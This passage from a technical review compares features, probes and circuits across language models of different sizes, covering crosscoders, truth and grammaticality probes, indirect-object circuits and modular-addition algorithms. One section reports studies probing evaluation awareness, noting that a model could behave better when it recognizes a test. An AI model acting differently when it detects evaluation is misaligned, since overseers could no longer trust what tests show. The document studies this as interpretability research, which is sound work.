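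BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, showed the opposite of refinement. Early in training, it had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. Later, it had more features that covered several languages at once, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. If greater size had a similar effect, a large model might merge several of a small model's features into a broader one.

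### Whether training time can stand in for size

Later checkpoints and larger models both predict text better, but a feature that persists through training is weaker evidence than one that reappears in a larger model. This is because a later checkpoint inherits the earlier one's weights and keeps a feature unless training removes it, while a larger model starts from its own random weights and has to learn the feature from scratch.

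Findings about disappearing features are also hard to generalize to larger models. Features learned later in training have to share the same dimensions with older ones, so a small model may lose a feature because it has no room for both, while a larger model might keep both. Comparing Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at the same checkpoints could show whether features that fade in the smaller model last longer in the larger one.

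In the planted-task experiments, models of different sizes followed nearly the same learning curve only when the task was fairly common. Training time may therefore substitute reasonably well for size when features are common, but not when they are so rare that a small model never learns them.

### Crosscoders on small and large models

Researchers have trained a few crosscoders on models of different sizes, but they don't appear to have published a count of the features found only in the smaller model. In a first attempt that they described as very preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. Every latent therefore had 30 lengths, one for each layer of each model. They then looked for four patterns that could be added together in different amounts to approximate all the latents' lengths.

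All three models shared one pattern in their early layers and another in their late layers. In the middle layers, the smallest model had one pattern and the two larger models had another. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow. It could also mean that the smallest model has features there that the larger ones lack. But a latent that all three models share can combine both middle patterns, so the split alone doesn't show that any feature is exclusive to the smallest model or to the larger ones. The number of latents with only the smallest model's pattern would be more informative.

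Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied a training method in which a small model with 1.5 billion parameters writes answers and a teacher with 7 billion scores every token. They trained each crosscoder on three models: the small model before this training, the small model after it, and the teacher. After correcting the lengths for differences in model width, they counted a model as dominating a latent if it had more than half of the latent's total length. Two different teachers dominated only 42 and 30 latents.

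These low numbers are weak evidence of how much a larger model adds. Two of the three models are versions of the small one, so a teacher's direction has to be more than twice as long as the small model's to count as dominant. Even for the teacher-dominated latents, the small model's share averaged 0.19 before training and 0.19 after, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher. The small model's directions were therefore still about 31% as long as the teacher's.

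The same rule makes it almost impossible to find features that only the small model has. The training hardly changed which latents the small model used, so such a feature would have nearly equal lengths in the small model before and after training, and none in the teacher. Its shares would be about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so neither version would clearly have more than half. Finding no latents dominated by the small model is therefore not evidence that its features are a subset of the teacher's.

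Testing this would require a same-size baseline, just as matching separate SAEs does. One crosscoder would compare two small models that differ only in their random seed, and another, with the same settings, would compare one of them with a large model trained on the same data. If the small model had no more exclusive latents when paired with the large model than when paired with the other small model, the difference in size would not explain the features the large model lacks. If it had more, researchers could then check whether the large model's activations predict when those latents fire, and whether changing the matching direction in the large model affects its output in the same way.

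## Testing models of several sizes for the same known concept

SAEs and crosscoders can miss features that a model has, so some researchers choose a concept in advance, such as "this text is French", and test models of several sizes for it. If larger models have all the features of smaller ones, a concept detectable at one size should also be detectable at every larger size.

### Probing and sparse probing

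The usual test is a probe. A researcher collects texts labelled 1 for French and 0 for other languages, runs the model on them and records the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer. A linear probe then learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

is close to 1 for French texts and close to 0 for the others, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new texts, the layer contains the information in linear form. The researcher trains a new probe on each model instead of transferring one through a stitch, so the models' coordinates don't have to correspond.

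A sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons, and its other weights are zero. Researchers apply it to the neurons of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each of these neurons has its own nonlinearity, so it is more likely to mean something by itself than a single coordinate of the residual stream. High accuracy at $k = 1$ suggests that the model has a neuron dedicated to the concept. It doesn't prove this, because the neuron may also fire on rare things that the test texts don't include.

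### Over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made the most direct early comparison across sizes, testing seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 yes-or-no concepts. These included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people, such as their occupation.

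For each concept and layer, they trained a probe on 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and continued until one neuron was left. They scored each probe by its F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it finds. They then took the best layer in each model and averaged the scores over similar concepts.

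On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by type of concept. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size. Only the larger models had single neurons that worked well for facts about people and some contextual concepts, such as programming languages. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

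Gurnee and colleagues explain the first two patterns with the quantization model, in which every model learns the most useful things and larger models add rarer ones. However, a larger model can have a dedicated neuron for a concept that smaller models also represent. In one layer, they found three neurons that each fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. A small model could store facts about people across several neurons in the same way, and a probe limited to one neuron would miss them.

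### When one neuron becomes several

The simplest text properties may need more neurons in larger models because of neuron splitting, in which several specific neurons replace a general one. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of words in all capitals. A small model might have one neuron for all of them, while a larger model might refine it into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet.

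Suppose abbreviations make up 50% of the capitalized words, constants 30% and shouting 20%, and each of the large model's neurons fires on every word of one kind and nothing else. The best single neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The F1 rises to 0.89 with two neurons and 1 with three. The small model scores 1 with a single neuron. A researcher who looked only at $k = 1$ would conclude that the larger model represents capitals less well, although it makes all the same distinctions and more.

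A low score at $k = 1$ and a high one at $k = 3$ could also mean superposition, as with "social security". The scores can't distinguish superposition from splitting, but the neurons' activations sometimes can. If the concept has split, usually only one of the three neurons fires on a given word, whereas in superposition all three fire together. This check fails when a concept combines others. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. All three would fire together without superposition.

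### The French neuron

To test whether the models used the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set single neurons to zero and measured the loss. Removing a neuron for French made predictions worse on French text and hardly affected other text. The loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Both models therefore have a neuron for French, but the larger model depends on its neuron much less. The effect fell by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons rose by a factor of about 43, from 12,000 to 524,000. With one neuron per model, the similarity between these factors could be a coincidence. The larger model may have other neurons that indicate French, which a sparse probe can easily overlook because adding a second neuron with the same information doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. Removing all of each model's French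 neurons at once would show whether the larger model relies less on the concept or has only spread it over more neurons.

The difference matters to someone who wants to act on the feature. A probe finds the concept in both models, but switching off one neuron noticeably impairs the small model's French and would do almost nothing to the large model's.

### Truth in Llama 2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied a more abstract concept, whether a statement is true. They tested three of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. Their main probe subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones and uses the difference as the direction for truth.

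They first plotted each model's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts, the 7-billion-parameter model's activations clustered by superficial properties, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" was the opposite of that for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both comparisons.

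A feature other than truth could produce the opposite directions. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model mainly represents whether the first number is bigger. A bigger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other kind backwards.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent superficial properties and that larger ones represent more general concepts. Their plots show only what varies most, so they don't establish that larger models drop the superficial features. The 70-billion-parameter model could still have a feature for "eighty" that accounts for less of the variation or appears in an earlier layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model's early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers, both sets separated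 along a common direction. This resembles the change between model sizes.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a single model can have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one or a few, and that the specific directions were more effective for steering. Finding a general truth direction in a large model is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the specific ones found in a smaller model.

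Probes trained on one kind of statement worked better on other kinds in the larger models. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. But truth directions that generalized better didn't always have more influence on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations for false translations and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true", from 0 for no change to 1 for full confidence. With the main probe, the smaller of these two models scored higher, with 0.77 against 0.58 for a direction from statements about cities and 0.71 against 0.67 for one from "larger than" statements. With a standard logistic regression probe, the larger model scored higher, with 0.55 against 0.13 for cities and 0.61 against 0.28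 for "larger than" statements.

### Negation, layers and newer models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the test of negation on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

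The probes beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, and five in Llama-3.1-70B (all six in its instruction-tuned version). They also beat chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than Llama-2-13B, so size is not the only cause. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability. As a control, they trained probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Those probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a topic where probes on the trained model scored 1, so the probes weren't creating the distinction themselves.

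Part of the difference between models could come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But it had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements from layers 4 to 10, and it worked on both only in the middle layers. A researcher who probed a small model at too early a layer and a large one at a late enough layer would wrongly attribute the effect of layer depth to model size.

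Other work on recent models also finds clearer signs of truth in larger ones. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found weaker separation between true and false statements in the smaller of its Gemma and Qwen models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) chose between answers to questions using a few of the vectors that feed-forward neurons write to the residual stream. Within a model family, this worked better in larger models. But larger models also know more of the answers, so the result doesn't show that they represent truth differently.

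### Space, time and the text-only baseline

A probe can also predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, then trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates or each other item's date. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that a probe predicts on items not used in training. $R^2$ rose with size in both families they tested, Pythia from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion. For headline dates, for example, it rose from 0.56 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.75 in the largest.

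Some of this accuracy could come from the names alone, since a place whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in Japan. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well a predictor does using only counts of short letter sequences in each name. The last column of the table gives this baseline.

| Places | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Name alone |
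|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |

For world places, the 7-billion-parameter model closes about 70% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and the 70-billion-parameter model closes 77%. Both clearly represent more than the spelling of a place's name, and the larger model represents somewhat more than the smaller one. For New York places, even the largest model's score is within the baseline's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark took that model's lead over the smaller ones as a hint that big enough models might form detailed maps of cities, but the probe may only be picking up borough names and street numbers.

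The same text-only baseline supports the work on truth. Garg found that wording alone predicts the truth of number comparisons with an accuracy of at least 0.97, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those statements is weak evidence of a truth feature. The text-only predictor trained on number comparisons did no better than chance on Spanish translations, while the probes reached 0.97. Transfer between datasets is therefore much better evidence than accuracy within one.

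A probe can predict location accurately even if the model has no feature for location. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might only represent which country a place is in. A probe could then multiply each country feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, giving a fairly accurate latitude that the model never computes. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Leaving the country out raised this error from about 0.07 to about 0.16, still well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probes weren't relying on country features alone. But the 70-billion-parameter model did no better on omitted countries than the 13-billion-parameter one, and its higher $R^2$ may partly reflect more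 detailed knowledge of which region each place is in.

Intervening on a model gives better evidence that it uses a feature. In Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing the activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. They conjecture that models represent position with a mesh at several levels of detail, and that larger models add finer levels, such as neighbourhoods within cities. If so, larger models would keep the coarse features and refine them.

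### Grammar and awareness of evaluation

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested a single concept, grammaticality, across an unusually large range of model sizes. Li and Kim trained the same kind of probe as Marks and Tegmark on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested each probe on 67 datasets, each targeting one type of error. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate, by at least 5%, than probes trained on shuffled labels.

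The success rate rose from 13% of the datasets for Pythia-14M to 94% for Qwen3-14B, and model size predicted it better than any other factor Li and Kim examined. The probes weren't just detecting improbable sentences. When they were trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points in any model.

Inclusion predicts a higher success rate at larger sizes, but the rate doesn't show which datasets the probes succeeded on. In Pythia-14M they succeeded on nine of the 67, and inclusion requires them to succeed on the same nine in every larger Pythia model. The results for each dataset could show whether they do, at least for what a probe can detect in the final layer, the only layer Li and Kim used.

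For evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, the scores fell in one family as the models grew. This ability matters because a model could behave better when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grew with size as a power law. The study left out Qwen models because their results were anomalous. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them and tested more sizes per family. The table gives the best layer's AUROC, that layer's position (0 is the start of the network and 1 the end), and how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt was a test.

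| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |

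In Qwen 2.5, the signal shows no clear trend with model size. With 400 test prompts, chance can shift each AUROC by about 0.03, so some of the differences between neighbouring sizes may be noise. The position of the best layer changes much more, from the end of the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models to the very beginning in the two largest. Comparing these models at one fixed depth would therefore be misleading about which of them have the concept.

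The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models also show that a concept can be decodable without showing up in behaviour. They have the family's highest probe scores but do no better than chance when asked about the concept.

The Gemma 2 results are the closest example of a larger model losing a feature. The smallest model does best on both measures, and the largest is barely above chance on either. But Manek derived each probe's direction from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, at the token where the model gives its answer, then applied it to separate test prompts and averaged the scores over all the tokens of each one. The 27-billion-parameter model could represent the distinction along a direction that this procedure doesn't find. Training a probe on half of the test prompts and testing it on the other half would show whether the information is there, as long as a text-only baseline ruled out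 differences in wording as the explanation. The Gemma 2 models were also trained differently, so size may not be the cause of the decline.

### Concepts that nobody thought to test

Researchers chose all these concepts because people recognize them and, in most cases, because they expected capable models to have them. They were therefore unlikely to find a feature peculiar to small models. If a small model relies on a makeshift rule that a larger one no longer needs, the rule probably has no name and no labelled dataset. Success on 100 familiar concepts is thus weak evidence about the rest of a small model's features.

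One remedy is to take the labels from the small model. A researcher could record how strongly one of its neurons or latents fires on each token, then train a probe on the large model to predict those values. Gurnee and colleagues suggest studying splitting in a similar way, by predicting a general neuron's activation from the sum of a few more specific ones. If a few of the large model's neurons together predicted the small model's neuron for capitals, and each fired on different words, the feature would have split. If even a probe with access to every neuron in every layer failed, the large model would probably lack the feature in linear form. A second small model, trained from a different seed, would again provide the baseline.

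## Whether larger models solve a task with the same circuit

Probes can show that a small and a large model both represent a concept, but not whether they compute with it in the same way. To find out, researchers compare the models' circuits, which are the components (usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and connections that carry out a task.

### How researchers find a circuit

The best-known example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this in GPT-2 small in 2022. Researchers score a model by its logit difference,

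$$L = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}),$$

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.

They use activation patching to find the components responsible. They run the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". They then run the normal prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. Suppose $L$ is 4 on the normal prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If patching one head lowers $L$ to 2, that head accounts for a quarter of the total change. Path patching changes only what one component passes to a particular later component, which shows whether the connection between them matters.

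Patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the simplest estimate, which multiplies the change in a component's activation by the sensitivity of $L$ to that activation:

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}.$$

Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, $x$ is the normal prompt and $x'$ is the corrupted one. The estimate fails where $L$ has levelled off. Suppose $L$ rises one for one with an activation until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers $L$ by 1. But the estimate is zero, because the sensitivity at 2 is zero.

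Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the average sensitivity is 0.6. The estimate is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is much closer to the true value of −1.

Researchers then keep the highest-scoring components or connections and replace the activations of everything else with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model still gives "Mary" about as large an advantage as before, the circuit is faithful. Passing this test shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but other circuits in the same model might pass it too.

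### The same tasks in Pythia models of different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Besides indirect objects, they tested three other tasks:

- choosing a pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" for Paul
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
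- choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are"

For each model and task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

All the models except the smallest ended training with similar performance, and most learned each task after a similar amount of text. The attention heads that the tasks depend on also appeared after similar amounts of text. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time, appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million, while those with 410 million to 2.8 billion were faster.

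Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the models solved the indirect object task in the same way. In the Pythia models, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

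For each step, they measured the effect of disabling the expected heads as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and they were above 70% for the last step. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Of the models that did, only the 160-million-parameter one had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

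This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs, but with a share of 50%, other components could still contribute a lot, and those could differ between sizes. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and verbs, and 0.9 for years. Larger models have more heads overall, so their circuits don't necessarily take up a larger share of the model. The additional heads might divide up the same work or do something new, and counting them doesn't show which.

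### The same algorithm with different features

When researchers say that a circuit recurs, they may mean that two models go through the same steps, that the same types of component carry out those steps, or that the components pass the same features to each other. Two models can share the steps and component types without sharing the features. Suppose that both models use inhibition heads for the same step, but the small model's heads pass on "the repeated name is John", while the large model's pass on "the repeated name is the first one in the sentence". A direction that encodes "John" in the small model's signal would then have no counterpart in the large model's.

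Tigges and colleagues tested the steps and the types of attention head. They didn't compare features, and they hoped later work would check their conclusions on circuits made of SAE latents. Their results therefore support a weaker claim than the claim that smaller models' features are subsets of larger models' features.

Even within one model, an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. In Pythia-160M, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost this ability just as another head gained it. The model still performed both tasks. A researcher who recorded only which heads were involved would have concluded that the circuit had changed, even though it still followed the same steps.

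### Repairing GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small to study the larger GPT-2 medium. They found all the same types of head, but one type behaved differently. Both models have negative mover heads, which lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names, possibly to keep the model from becoming overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, one of these heads attends only to the repeated name, lowering its score, and contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

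Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a different task. Each prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its circuit was similar to the one for indirect objects, except that content-gatherer heads replaced the inhibition heads. The content-gatherer heads pass information to the mover heads about which object the question concerns. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made no difference.

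The inhibition heads were still active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all three colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more like the indirect object circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads responded as expected from the indirect object circuit.

The repair is stronger evidence than finding similar heads, because the team used their understanding of the circuit to predict the effects of a change. Only a description of the algorithm carried over from GPT-2 small. The team still had to search GPT-2 medium for the heads, and they designed the repair from measurements of that model. The result shows that researchers can use a small model's circuit to decide what to look for in a larger one, but not that they can transfer an intervention without examining the larger model first.

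### Circuits that overlap for the wrong reason

In GPT-2 medium, 25 of the 32 heads most important for either task were important for both. This 78% overlap may not indicate a shared mechanism, because Li and Subramani found that overlap can be high even between unrelated tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

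The circuits were found with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, the second of which uses a modified gradient. Their overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 7, and the two tasks' circuits would share about 14. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task.

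Feed-forward blocks explain much of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, or 234 components in total. On a typical addition problem, nearly all of EAP-IG's top 24 components were among the model's 26 feed-forward blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

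Removing circuits gave a similar result. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits found with relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits are important to the model, but they mostly contain components that every task needs.

This weakens claims that a circuit recurs across models when overlap is the only evidence. For example, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models are 52% to 82% similar in structure. If circuits for unrelated tasks were equally similar, these figures would not be evidence of a shared circuit specific to modular arithmetic.

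The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues' result. They compared only attention heads, so feed-forward blocks can't have inflated their 78% figure, and their repair tested the mechanism directly. The objection is also weaker against the three-step algorithm in Pythia, because Tigges's team checked what the heads do. But they measured circuit sizes only with EAP-IG, and another method might have produced a different trend.

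A better test would include a second task as a control. A researcher could match components by function to compare a small model's indirect object circuit with a large model's circuits for indirect objects and for addition, then repeat the comparison with a second method. If the small model's circuit were more like the large model's indirect object circuit than its addition circuit under both methods, the similarity would be specific to the task.

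Circuits built from smaller units are more specific to a task but less consistent across its examples. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons shared across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and only somewhat more consistent, with 17% shared compared with 9%. A researcher looking for a small model's feature circuit in a larger model would therefore have trouble defining it even in the small one. Larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific, but the study didn't test any above 4 billion parameters.

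### Circuits that differ without a different mechanism

Low overlap can be just as misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a token sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They grouped tokens by their frequency in Pythia's training data and searched for a separate circuit in each frequency range, repeating each search three times.

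The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections, but connections found with tokens of one frequency also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most frequency ranges shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Replacing internal activations from one range with those from another also did not break the computation. Even repeated searches within the same range produced different circuits that did the same thing, so different connections do not necessarily mean that a model has a special mechanism for rare tokens.

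To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer. They first confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these networks. They then ran the tests on those networks and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

All these comparisons were within a single model, so they don't show that Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B copy sequences in the same way. But because two searches of the same model can find different connections, a difference in connections between a small and a large model's circuits isn't enough to establish reorganization.

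### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known evidence that a model's size can change the algorithm it learns comes from tiny networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found two algorithms that such networks use. Both start by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/n$ and $n$ is how many numbers there are.

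In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint lies on a line whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network can read the answer from the line. But the distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers, and the score becomes

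$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The same happens with 2 and 8, although their sum is different. Networks overcome this by using several circles with different values of $w$. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy, and three together gave 91%.

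Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of widths from 32 to 512, using a setting that mixed normal attention with constant attention, which weights all tokens equally. Networks with more normal attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with less tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the Clock, so a narrow and a wide network with the same setting could learn different algorithms, even though both answered every test problem correctly. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because widening a network makes its feed-forward layer, which the Pizza mostly relies on, more powerful but does less for attention.

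Depth also affected how the networks arranged the numbers. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged them in circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that both algorithms are versions of a more general one. In this account, each neuron fires for a group of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies pick out different groups. The correct answer stands out because it belongs to all of these groups. The Chinese remainder theorem is an exact version of this idea. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it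 must be 10. The networks' groups are approximate, and the number of frequencies the networks need grows with the logarithm of $n$.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had released. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and found that, in both networks, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group. The activations along these directions formed the same disc, the arrangement that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

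In Zhong's measurements, a typical Clock network's score for the correct answer depended much less on the distance between the two inputs than a Pizza network's did, so width may still change how a network carries out the computation. But if the first-layer representations are the same, this difference looks more like a variation within one algorithm than a switch between two, and the Clock and the Pizza are no longer a clear example of reorganization.

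Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks keep four values for each frequency, $(\cos wa, \sin wa, \cos wb, \sin wb)$. Adding the first to the third and the second to the fourth gives the two coordinates of the disc, so a linear map can turn the four values into the disc. No map can do the reverse, because 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 have the same point on the disc but different sets of four values. This is linear inclusion in one direction only, but it results from how the network receives its inputs, not from its size.

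### The same method with a different choice of features

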